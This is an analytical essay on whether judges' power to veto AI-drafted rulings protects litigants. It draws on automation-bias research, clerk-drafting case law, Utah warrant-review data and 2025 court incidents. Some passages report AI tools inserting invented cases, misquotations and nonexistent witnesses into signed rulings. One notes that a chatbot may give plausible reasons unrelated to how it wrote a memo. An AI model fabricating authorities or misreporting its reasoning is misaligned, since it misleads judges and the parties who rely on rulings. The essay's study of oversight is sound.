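The assistant's output falls between a risk score and a full AI draft ruling. It gives a yes-or-no answer, like a bail formula, but adds a sentence or two of explanation and a quotation. A draft ruling gives a conclusion and pages of reasons. There are several reasons to doubt that judges would override a draft as freely as they do a score.

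Judges in Dane County could decide on bail without help, and usually reached the same answer as the formula. They could therefore compare the recommendation with their own view, but a judge who starts from an AI draft may not have formed one. Rejecting a draft also takes more work than overriding a score, because someone has to write a replacement.

The biggest difference between a score and a draft may be that the draft gives reasons. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments, one of them with clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A judge who doubts a draft can be reassured by its fluent reasoning even if the conclusion is wrong, whereas a score of eight comes with no reasoning to reassure them. Other experiments suggest that explanations do less harm, and sometimes help, when they let the user check the evidence,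 which is why the Default Assistant quotes the file.

How AI output is presented can matter more than whether the reader has any. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI-highlighted passages, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Unlike a summary, which can be read in place of the document, highlighting directs readers to the text itself.

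In an earlier experiment that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries against the original complaints. One kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 seconds to 83. They said it also made them trust the summaries more, which is a benefit only if the summaries were reliable.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that relied on a chatbot's rent calculation instead of better evidence, documents that nobody disputed. But an enforcement office is not a court, and a single case cannot show how common the mistake is. An experiment that gave judges full AI drafts with planted errors and counted how many they found would settle the matter, but nobody has run one yet.

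### Anchoring, vigilance and lost skill

Without that experiment, predictions about drafts have to rest on psychological studies of how people check work done by other people or machines. Only some of those studies involved judges.

Anchoring is the tendency to let an initial figure pull later estimates towards it, and researchers have tested it on judges many times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments with invented cases, including one in which numbers rolled on dice influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions. They also cite, as evidence of anchoring, a study of real sentences by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, who looked at cases where somebody had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. This is closer to the problem of a faulty draft. A judge who had spotted the miscalculation would have had no reason to be swayed by it.

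This research makes it plausible that an AI draft would influence even a judge who meant to ignore it. It applies most directly when the draft proposes a number, such as an award of $40,000. It is less certain that a draft granting a motion would have the same effect. In Dane County, a recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points. A judge who decides before opening the draft would avoid most of its influence.

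Researchers in aviation and other fields have found that vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare and unpredictable events, declines when people monitor a machine that nearly always works. The decline seems to be worse when the machine appears more capable and when the person has other tasks while monitoring it. Both conditions apply to a judge with good software and a full calendar. If one draft in 50 is wrong, a judge who reads ten a day receives a wrong one about once a week, and has to check all 50 carefully to catch it.

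No one has tested this on judges who review AI drafts. The falling influence of risk scores in Virginia suggests the opposite, but judges there could see defendants whose scores they thought were wrong, which would have kept them sceptical. The Stanford experiment doesn't settle it either, because the assistant made roughly one mistake for every two cases. A student who reviewed 12 cases would have met about six mistakes in a single evening, and errors that frequent tend to keep people alert. With a better assistant, students might have produced more accurate results while checking less carefully.

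People who stop doing a task and only supervise it gradually become worse at the task, and then worse at supervising it. The evidence for this comes from pilots, drivers and doctors. Legal judgment plausibly fades in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does. Judge Rodriguez could find the faults in his AI draft because he had already written the ruling himself. A judge who has never had to write a ruling might find fewer, but researchers would need years to find out. Younger staff attorneys are probably more at risk than today's judges, who learned their skills before the software existed.

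### Whether nominal review is worse than none

If judges do become poor reviewers, there is a serious argument that having them review AI output could protect people less than openly letting software decide.

A legislature that wanted software to decide small debt claims without a judge would have to pass a law allowing it. Opponents would demand proof that the software was accurate, and probably published error rates and an easy way to reach a human. A court that buys the same software to assist judges faces far fewer demands, because people assume a judge will check the output. If the judge checks very little, the software in effect decides the claims without having met the standard for doing so. The parties are then less protected than they think, and the judge takes the blame for the software's mistakes.

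Los Angeles began its pilot before Learned Hand had published any accuracy results, although a pilot is partly a way to get them. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examined the EU's rules for high-risk court software and concluded that overseeing it is too big a task for the judges who use it to manage alone.

But the argument holds only if judges check very little, and the risk-score research does not support that. The law students did not accept the assistant's answers without checking them either. Weak review is still useful if it does more good than harm, and in the Stanford experiment it seems to have done slightly more good.

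The veto also lets a judge correct a missed error when a party points it out, as the tenant's lawyer could. Under open delegation, somebody would have to design and staff a replacement for that power, and a legislature in a hurry might not provide one. The chance to point out errors does little for defendants in debt cases, since 94% of them never respond.

The better reply is that courts can keep the judge and still remove the problem, by testing an assistant as strictly as they would test a replacement, on the assumption that nobody will check its work. The EU's approach partly does this, because a promise of human review does not exempt a drafting tool from the high-risk class. Banks also keeps judges involved, but in a different role from checking each output alone. The argument therefore succeeds against a court that uses the veto as a reason not to test its software, but it doesn't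 show that the veto itself makes anyone worse off.

### When the software follows the law and the judge does not

All of this assumes that judges who disagree with the software are usually right. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. They took an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges and repeated it on the language model GPT-5.

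The invented case concerned a woman severely injured in a car her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law would cap these damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

The correct answer depended on which state the judge was supposed to be sitting in. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other, so the two rules gave opposite answers. The materials also made either the woman or the driver more sympathetic.

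GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They seem to have disliked the limit on damages, which 31% of them applied although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Sympathy for either side did not explain their mistakes.

*Judge AI*, the earlier experiment by the same researchers, had found something similar using a war crimes appeal and an older model, GPT-4o. The model mostly followed precedent, and its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. The 31 federal judges were influenced mostly by sympathy for the defendant and little by precedent. When precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time.

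Now suppose that GPT-5 drafts the ruling in the car accident case and the 61 judges review its drafts independently. Each judge reads the file, forms a view and changes the draft if it conflicts with that view. Every draft is correct, so *p* is zero. If the judges decide as they did in the experiment, 48% of the final rulings will be wrong. These judges would fully meet the usual tests of meaningful review, but the parties would be better off with Judge Clark, who signs drafts without reading them.

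That conclusion assumes the judges' answers were errors. South Dakota's test leaves room for judgment, and Posner and Saran are not certain that it required the law of the friends' home state. A judge who chose the other state may have been using discretion that the law allows. Legal realists would add that judges have always bent rules to avoid unjust results, and that the law develops partly because they do. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down limits of this kind on damages. If a model had always applied such limits perfectly, those courts might never have had a reason to reconsider them.

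*Judge AI* suggests that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. The law students in the war crimes experiment behaved much more like the model than like the professional judges. If following precedent more closely made GPT-4o a better judge, the students would also be better judges than the professionals, which few people believe. The argument is clever but not decisive, because students might be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at setting aside their sympathies.

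The experiments also left out the part of judging where software is most likely to fail. Both gave the model agreed or established facts, so GPT-5 did not have to find a date of birth in a 600-page file or decide which witness was lying. The judges never saw an AI draft, and some might have changed their minds if they had read a clear explanation of the correct rule. A model's success at applying rules also doesn't extend to every judicial task. In Dane County, a language model did worse than the judges at bail decisions, which required predicting how a person would behave.

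The veto therefore has the best chance of improving a ruling when the judge knows a fact that the software missed, or when the law gives the judge discretion. Wyoming's rule gives very little. Yet only a third of the few judges who had the version where the rule required the lower damages and the injured woman was the sympathetic party applied the rule. A judge who overrode a correct draft in that case would have used the veto as courts describe it, and the driver would have owed $500,000 more than the law allowed.

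## How the veto works when people write the drafts

Judges have long approved or rejected drafts written by law clerks and staff attorneys, as well as proposed orders submitted by lawyers. Defenders of AI drafting argue that a language model changes nothing important about this arrangement. The comparison can also be used to test how well the veto works, because some courts have kept records of what judges do with other people's drafts.

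### The clerk analogy

Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to write two paragraphs in his style, found them "not bad", and wrote a horrified column about it in the Daily Journal. The fullest reply came from Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026). She argued that every one of his objections applies equally to law clerks and staff attorneys, who draft memos and tentative rulings every day for judges to revise and sign. She wrote that American courts have worked like this for over a century and "no one has ever called it an ...". If Gilbert never adopted a clerk's wording, she added, he is "an outlier of one". The Los Angeles court's spokesman has also compared AI to law clerks and staff attorneys.

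McCormack also asks what happens to litigants without the software. She describes a single mother whose summary judgment motion has sat in a pile for 14 months, and a defendant who has waited two years because nobody has time to read his motion. For them, the alternative to an AI draft is a longer wait, not prompt attention from a thoughtful judge.

Anyone who would ban AI drafts but keep clerks has to name a difference between the two that matters to the litigant. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney who worries about AI in criminal cases, said that a clerk's suggested ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position, which makes such a difference harder to name. If he is right, the influence of a first draft is an old problem that AI only adds to.

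### The duty to consider the evidence

In a long dispute over livestock fees, the US Supreme Court considered how much a decision-maker may leave to staff. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that agencies could charge for buying and selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. Another official had heard the oral argument but did not make the decision.

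In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes ruled that the government had to answer this allegation, because the law entitled the agencies to a full hearing. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote, and he called this duty "akin to that of a judge". He allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, so long as the Secretary then considered and appraised it himself.

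Hughes also rejected the defence that a court need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings. He replied that the law gives findings their weight because it assumes that whoever made them has considered the evidence. By that reasoning, Judge Clark wronged the tenant by signing the order against them without reading it, even though the order was correct.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court three more times. During the litigation, the trial court let the agencies question the Secretary in person about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In 1941 Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because "such an examination of a judge would be destructive of judicial responsibility". Fifty years later Russell, a federal appeals judge, noted that courts had consistently followed the rule against such questioning, though they leave room for exceptions.

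Together, the *Morgan* cases require the decision-maker to consider the evidence but generally prevent the losing party from asking whether they did. One good reason for this limit is that losing parties could otherwise put judges through a second trial about how they decided the first. The Secretary's answers were also reassuring, because he had worked through an enormous record much as judges do. But the limit leaves compliance with the duty largely to the decision-maker's conscience.

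### Rulings copied from one side

When a judge copies from the winning side's lawyers, the losing party has a better chance of proving that the judge did not do the work, because it can compare the two documents. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge had adopted the winning side's proposed findings of fact. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) recounts that the appeal court examined the findings especially closely because it had often condemned this practice. The US Supreme Court held that even findings copied word for word are the trial court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

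*Anderson* did not protect a judge in Pennsylvania who copied a whole opinion. John Bright had sued Westmoreland County and several officials after a man on probation murdered his daughter. By Bright's account, which nobody rebutted, Judge Arthur Schwab announced that he would dismiss the case before Bright had responded to the defendants' motions. The defendants' lawyers supplied an opinion at Schwab's request, and he issued it almost verbatim. The opinion rejected some claims on a ground the defendants' motions had not raised.

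In *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, sent the case back for an independent review. It held that an opinion is "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims", and found nothing in the record showing that Judge Schwab had done so. Schwab conceded little. Litigation and Trial's *How Closely Can Judges' Opinions Mirror Filings?* (2008) quotes his reply that many documents judges sign start as lawyers' work, and he asked why else courts would receive lawyers' drafts on disk. The practice persists. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia judge signed a lawyer's proposed order that cited invented cases.

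The Supreme Court of Canada was more forgiving in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). A trial judge had found three doctors, a nurse and a hospital liable for a baby's brain damage and awarded about $4 million. He had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without acknowledgement. An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It presumed that the judge had been honest and impartial, and held that copying would rebut this only if it would convince a reasonable observer that he had not considered the evidence and decided independently. The presumption stood because the judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the damages.

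The Canadian court then turned to the merits and cleared four of the five defendants. The trial judge had misunderstood the evidence about one of them, a doctor, and blamed the other three for conduct that had not caused the injury. A judge can therefore pass the legal test for independent thought and still be wrong about most of the people he held liable. The case doesn't prove that copying led to the mistakes, since judges who write every word also make them.

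An English case from the same year ended similarly. A father and son lost a claim over debts on their trading accounts, in a judgment taken almost entirely from the closing submissions of the trading company's barrister. They also lost their appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. In New Law Journal's summary of the ruling, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may use a lawyer's text extensively with proper acknowledgement, but must make clear that they considered the other side's case and reached an independent judgment. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, criticises such copying even when the judge acknowledges the source, because the public expects judges to work out their own analysis from a neutral position.

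All these courts tolerated a good deal of copying, and the Canadian court explained most plainly that it presumes the judge did the work. In *Bright*, the appeal court lost confidence that Schwab had done the work because he had copied nearly everything and had apparently decided before hearing one side. In *Cojocaru*, a few changes and some paragraphs in the judge's own words were enough to preserve the presumption.

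An AI draft would pass this test easily. It can address both sides' arguments, and Learned Hand's software can imitate the judge's own style. The losing party also has no other document to compare the ruling with. The Los Angeles rule that judges must edit every draft would produce the kind of small changes that satisfied the Canadian court. Appeals are therefore a poor way to find out whether judges sign drafts without thinking, though this doesn't mean that they usually do.

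### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's system for approving search warrants provides much better evidence, because it records how long judges take. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone fills in an electronic form and swears to the facts that justify the search. The judge on call opens the application and either refuses it, giving a reason, or approves it and issues a warrant that the software has mostly filled in. Like a judge reviewing an AI draft, this judge has complete power to refuse a document that somebody else drafted.

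de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed about 33,500 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved 93% of them on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute.

The median approved application had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal text faster and can skip the standard wording, but the time a judge spent on an application had almost no correlation with its length (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Routine drunk-driving cases don't explain the speed of approvals either, because leaving them out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

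Judges took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve an application and 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse one. Refusals ought to be quicker, since a judge can stop reading on finding that one essential element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it. The system may encourage this by requiring judges to explain refusals but not approvals, a mild penalty of the kind that makes a veto harder to use.

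The researchers do not call this rubber-stamping. Judges refused some applications, and their approval rates varied from below 80% to nearly 100%, even within one district. Former prosecutors spent about two minutes longer on each application than other judges and approved fewer. But among 231 randomly chosen approved applications, the researchers found several with very thin grounds. In one, police who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show.

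Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the study's three-minute figure is a median and its mean is nine minutes, even without the 17 longest reviews. A judge who leaves an application open on the screen for an hour raises the mean without reading more carefully. An average of 12 minutes could be accurate even if half of all reviews took three minutes or less. An American study from 1985, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

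A more generous explanation for the approval rate is that police officers learn what judges refuse and write their applications accordingly, so a veto could keep standards high even if judges seldom used it. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of the result, but believe hurried judges also miss bad applications. They can't tell how much each explanation contributes, because they had no copies of the refused applications and no independent count of how many deserved refusal. An AI model would not improve in the same way unless its maker collected judges' refusals and used them to change it.

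Warrants also differ from most rulings because the judge hears only from the police and may be handling several urgent matters at night. In a contested motion, each side has a lawyer looking for mistakes in the other's case. Utah's warrants are a better guide to unopposed cases, such as the Los Angeles default judgments, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on a file.

### Staff attorneys in the appeal courts

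Federal appeals courts would be a closer comparison. Their staff attorneys draft short rulings in many routine appeals, and a three-judge panel then approves or changes them. But these courts keep the drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often a panel changes the result or compare the errors judges corrected with those they missed.

There is some indirect evidence on how heavy workloads affect these judges. After September 11, 2001, a change in deportation policy sent many more immigration cases to some federal appeal courts. The legal scholar Bert Huang, whose work de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, found signs that judges in those courts identified fewer problems in trial court rulings on ordinary civil cases. The civil cases had not changed, but the judges had less time for them. They were reviewing other judges' rulings rather than their own staff's drafts, but an overloaded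 panel would probably have less time for both.

### How a language model differs from a clerk

A judge who doubts a clerk's memo can ask why it leaves out a particular case, and a clerk who has read the file can usually explain. The judge can ask a chatbot the same question, but it may give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it wrote the memo. The litigants can't question either the clerk or the chatbot. Software does have the advantage that it can log every search it ran and every document it opened, and few clerks could keep so complete a record.

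Clerks also have professional duties to keep confidences and avoid conflicts of interest, and a clerk who invented a precedent could lose their job. A model faces no such penalty, though the company that supplies it could lose contracts and damage its reputation. I doubt this difference matters much on its own. A clerk who fears being fired will still make mistakes when they have too many files, and a company can build in automatic checks that aren't affected by fatigue.

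A clerk's close work with one judge matters more. After a few months, the judge may know that the clerk is excellent on contracts and careless with dates, and can check the drafts accordingly. This trust has risks too, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that judges read applications from familiar, reliable officers less carefully. But a clerk's weaknesses rarely change overnight, whereas a software update can change a model's. The judge's experience with the old version then becomes a poor guide to what needs checking.

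Judges are also less familiar with the kinds of errors a model makes. Clerks who don't understand a point tend to write about it vaguely, so the judge knows to look more closely. A model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Judges who have learned to spot a weak memo from its writing may need a different method.

Clerks also write slowly, which limits how many drafts a judge receives. Easier drafting can raise that number. In Utah, warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to about 42 a day in January 2020, and de Figueiredo and colleagues think the electronic system was one reason, because it made applying quicker and easier. A court that gives its judges a language model could end up with far more drafts than they have time to read.

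The most important difference is that many judges can use the same model. Learned Hand's founder says courts in ten states already use its software, according to KFI AM 640. If 100 judges each have a clerk, and each clerk has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule that pauses a deadline until a child grows up, then on average five clerks will get it wrong. Their judges' rulings will conflict with those in other courtrooms, so lawyers will probably notice, and an appeal court can settle the conflict.

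Now suppose that all 100 judges use one model, which has a 5% chance of getting the rule wrong everywhere. On average, five courtrooms will still get the rule wrong, but the actual number will be either none or 100. If it is 100, there will be no conflict between the rulings to alert anyone to the mistake.

Real models are less uniform than this because their answers vary with the wording of the filings, though GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 200 runs of Posner and Saran's car accident case. That answer was correct, but a model that misapplied the rule might have been just as consistent.

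A shared error is at least easier to repair. Once somebody finds it, the supplier can correct the model for every court, and each court can search for the rulings the error affected. Nobody can correct or trace a few clerks' misunderstanding that way. Consistency is also valuable when the model is right, since two tenants with the same claim should not get different results just because they have different judges.

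### Testing software in bulk

Defenders of AI drafting can also reply that courts can test software far more thoroughly than they can test a clerk. A court could run a model on 1,000 closed motions, compare the drafts with the correct results, and repeat the test after every update. It could also change only the defendant's name to see whether the outcome changes, as Worledge and colleagues did with their assistant for default judgments. That test wouldn't work on a clerk, who would remember the first version. Judges usually hire clerks based on grades, references, a writing sample and an interview, which are a much weaker test of accuracy.

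I find this reply persuasive, and it could outweigh most of the differences between a model and a clerk. But it requires a lot of testing, because a small test can miss a rare error. If a court checks 300 drafts and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would produce 300 clean drafts about 5% of the time. Someone also has to know the right answer to each test case, and past rulings may be wrong.

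Still, if a court trusts AI drafts because they did well in a large test, its reason for trusting them does not depend on a judge's power to reject them.

### What the analogy proves

Courts have long accepted drafts written by other people, including law clerks, so a ruling is not illegitimate simply because the judge did not write the first draft. If American judges apply *Anderson* to AI drafts, a ruling that a model wrote and a judge signed will legally be the judge's own.

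The analogy does much less to show that the judge's review protects litigants. Defenders would need evidence that judges examine clerks' drafts closely, and in the most comparable large record, from Utah, the median review took three minutes. Judges may well take more care over rulings from their own chambers. If they don't, the quality of those rulings must depend mostly on the clerks, who read the files and were chosen and trained by the judges.

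In that case, a court that replaces a clerk with a model removes the main safeguard and keeps the judge's review, which added little protection. The model might be more accurate than the clerk, and litigants would then be better off. But the court would have to test the model to establish that, because a century of experience with clerks doesn't show how accurate a model is.

Critics can't fairly reject AI drafting just because a busy judge might approve a draft in three minutes, if busy judges already do that with documents that people write. The mother who has waited 14 months might reasonably prefer a well-tested AI draft and a hurried judge to another year of waiting. The ruling might also be more accurate than one drafted by an overworked clerk, but her judge would be no more answerable for it than for the clerk's.

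## Whether anyone can tell that the judge reviewed the draft

The last premise in the argument for the veto is that judges must answer for the decisions they sign. A judge who signs without proper review will answer for that only if somebody finds out. In 2025, readers found strong signs of poor review in rulings from four courts, three in the United States and one in Argentina.

### Judge Neals and the intern's research

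On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. He explained his decision in an opinion issued that day.

Three weeks later, the company's lawyers sent him a list of mistakes. Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the mistakes in a letter asking Neals to account for them. The opinion quoted decisions that did not contain the quoted words, and described courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. It also quoted CorMedix as announcing that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the source it cited contained no such statement. A case like this depends on what the company told investors, so inventing a statement by the company is a serious error.

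Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote. In his reply to the senator, Neals (2025) explained that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, breaking a ban on generative AI that he had given his staff only by word of mouth. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but this one reached the docket, the court's public record of the case, before any review. Neals did not say who put it there or whether he had read it. In August he issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the case. He also put the ban in writing and tightened his review procedure.

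By this account, the veto failed because nobody used it before the draft became a ruling. The opinion remained legally Neals's for three weeks. Shareholders in a related lawsuit had already cited it as precedent, according to a commentary on the website Xira.

### Judge Wingate and the missing explanation

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing a new law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. In a second letter, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record. Both sides noticed the errors, according to the Clarke County Tribune, and within two days the state's lawyers asked for a correction, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

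Wingate replaced the order the next day, gave the new version the original's date, and took the original off the public docket. When the state asked him to preserve the original and clarify what had happened, he refused, calling the mistakes "clerical" and saying no further explanation was warranted. A month later, a magistrate judge handling another of Wingate's cases ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

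At that stage, outsiders could only guess at what had caused the errors. News From The States reported that the order had the "hallmarks" of AI but that experts could not be certain. It noted that Grassley's letter was a general inquiry, not a subpoena. The state had appealed, so the appeals judges could have asked Wingate about the errors too.

Wingate (2025) replied to the senator that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had removed the original so that nobody would cite it. By "clerical", he said, he had meant that the mistakes came from a failure to check information and did not affect his core legal reasoning or the result.

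A second clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. The printouts would not have exposed the errors Grassley listed, because none of them was an invented case. A second clerk would have been more likely to catch them, since anyone who compared the order with the file could have seen that the four witnesses did not appear in the file.

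The two judges' letters share whole sentences. Each judge wrote of his ruling, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Both replied through the office that administers the federal courts and presumably worked from a common text. Shared wording is normal in official letters and does not make either account false, but makes it harder to tell how much of each comes from the judge's own knowledge.

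Both judges also wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the intern's or clerk's conduct, but neither described any penalty for himself. Elish's moral crumple zone again seems to describe court staff better than judges.

### A signed order in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The court had granted the divorce in 2022 after Sufyan Esaam notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a notice. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that she had moved to Texas and that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

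Shahid pointed this out on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. Lynch had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, so the trial judge had two chances to look them up. On appeal, Lynch ignored Shahid's point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose.

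The appeal judges suspected that Lynch had used AI but could not be sure. They made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, because their court corrects legal errors and cannot hear new evidence. They therefore did not establish whether the trial judge had read the order.

Shahid also had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, and they will not review findings that depend on the evidence. She overcame that presumption by showing that both cited cases were fictitious. If the order had cited real cases and misjudged how hard Esaam had looked for her, her appeal would have been much weaker.

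Eleven days after the decision, a trial judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued rules on AI and on certifying citations in briefs and proposed orders (Schwall, 2025, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*). A colleague, Emadi (2026), adopted an order with the same title a year later. Both orders apply to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Such rules should keep some invented cases from reaching judges, but a litigant cannot learn from them what a judge does with a proposed order before signing it.

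### A sentence left behind in Chubut

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. The main evidence was security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with the defendant, his clothes and his car. The defence challenged both, and the judge rejected the challenges in part IV of his ruling. A sentence just above the heading of part IV translates from Spanish as "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

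In October, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction and ordered a new trial in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). While studying the trial judge's reasons, the appeal judges had noticed a sentence left over from his conversation with an AI, which neither the defence nor the prosecution had raised. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the first opinion, thought the judge had probably delegated the decision to the AI. At the very least, he had not supervised it properly, since he had signed the ruling with that sentence still in it. He had also apparently given the AI people's names, against the province's rules. Estefanía conceded that without the leftover sentence, "we would never have discovered" that he had used AI.

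The sentence leaves unclear who first wrote part IV. "Re-edited" could mean that the judge had written it himself and wanted it tidied up, or that the AI was revising its own earlier attempt. The first would be ordinary editing, which the province's rules allow, but the second could be the delegation they forbid. The appeal judges could not tell which had happened because they did not know which assistant he had used or what he had asked it to do.

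Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed the annulment in March 2026 in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that the province's AI rules bind judges but that breaking them does not by itself invalidate a ruling. A court can annul a conviction only if there was a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or specific harm to a party, and uncertainty about how the judge produced the text does not meet either condition. The case went back to the appeal court for new judges to decide the defendant's original complaints about the evidence. The high court had also opened an ethics investigation of the trial judge, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*.

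### The mistakes that nobody notices

The four rulings came to light because of mistakes that a reader could confirm quickly: quotations that weren't in their sources, witnesses who weren't in the file, cases that weren't in any database, and a leftover line of chatbot conversation. Estefanía also found one clue in the Esquel ruling's reasoning, where the judge seemed to weigh the evidence before deciding whether it was valid, but she described it only after the leftover line had made her suspicious.

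A draft that the judge never examined may contain no such mistake. The order against the injured tenant, for example, would have real citations and accurate quotations. Its only error was overlooking that the deadline paused until the tenant turned 18. The tenant might appeal if a lawyer spotted the error, but nobody could tell whether the judge had considered the tenant's age and misunderstood the law or had never read the draft.

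Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution can respond only to errors that somebody detects. Once a court has issued a ruling, the parties and the public have to detect any errors in it.

Suppose a court issues 100 wrong rulings from AI drafts, of which ten cite an invented case and 90 overlook a fact. Readers discover nine of the invented cases but only three of the overlooked facts. Invented cases would then account for three-quarters of the court's known failures but only a tenth of its wrong rulings. If better software eliminated invented cases, known failures would fall from 12 to three, but wrong rulings would fall only from 100 to 90.

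Suppliers such as Learned Hand check citations automatically, so a drop in scandals like those of 2025 would be weak evidence that judges had begun to read more carefully. No one knows how many plausible drafts courts have issued without a judge examining them, though the number could be small.

### Correction after a challenge

Defenders of the veto can reasonably argue that accountability worked in these cases. CorMedix's lawyers complained, and Neals withdrew his opinion the next day. Wingate's faulty order lasted three days. Shahid won a new hearing, and the lawyer who had misled the court was penalized. Two federal judges had to explain themselves to a senator, who published their letters and commended them for admitting their mistakes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. This meets Bovens's definition fairly well,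 because the judges explained their conduct to people who could judge it, and they suffered bad publicity.

Courts have also always relied on the parties to catch human mistakes, and it would be odd to count a party's correction as a success when a tired judge misread the contract but as a failure when software made the same error.

That is a good defence of the courts' ability to correct errors, but it gives less support to the claim that judges answer for their review, because Wingate's own court never got an explanation from him. He refused to give the parties one and then gave it to a senator, who had no power to change the ruling. A national politician is unlikely to write to the judge in an ordinary eviction case.

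Correction also depends on someone objecting, and most defendants in Los Angeles debt cases never do. A default judgment that cites an invented case might stand because nobody reads it. Even Shahid, who did object, needed the appeal court's permission to be heard.

### What parties, appeal courts and disciplinary bodies can see

The parties see the ruling and usually the file. Unless the court tells them, they don't know whether software wrote the ruling, and they are unlikely to be able to tell from the prose. Naito cites research in which people distinguished AI text from human text with only modest accuracy. A losing party can show that the ruling gets a fact wrong, but not that the judge failed to check for the error.

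An appeal court sees the same ruling and the case record, and generally presumes that the judge did the work. The Georgia court could not investigate how the order came about. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut went further, holding that an appeal court should not try, because a judge's deliberation is secret and only the written reasons are open to review. But it also ruled that human control of AI must be "real, critical and prior" to the decision. A judge in Chubut must therefore review AI output before signing, but a defendant cannot overturn a conviction just by showing that nobody can verify the review.

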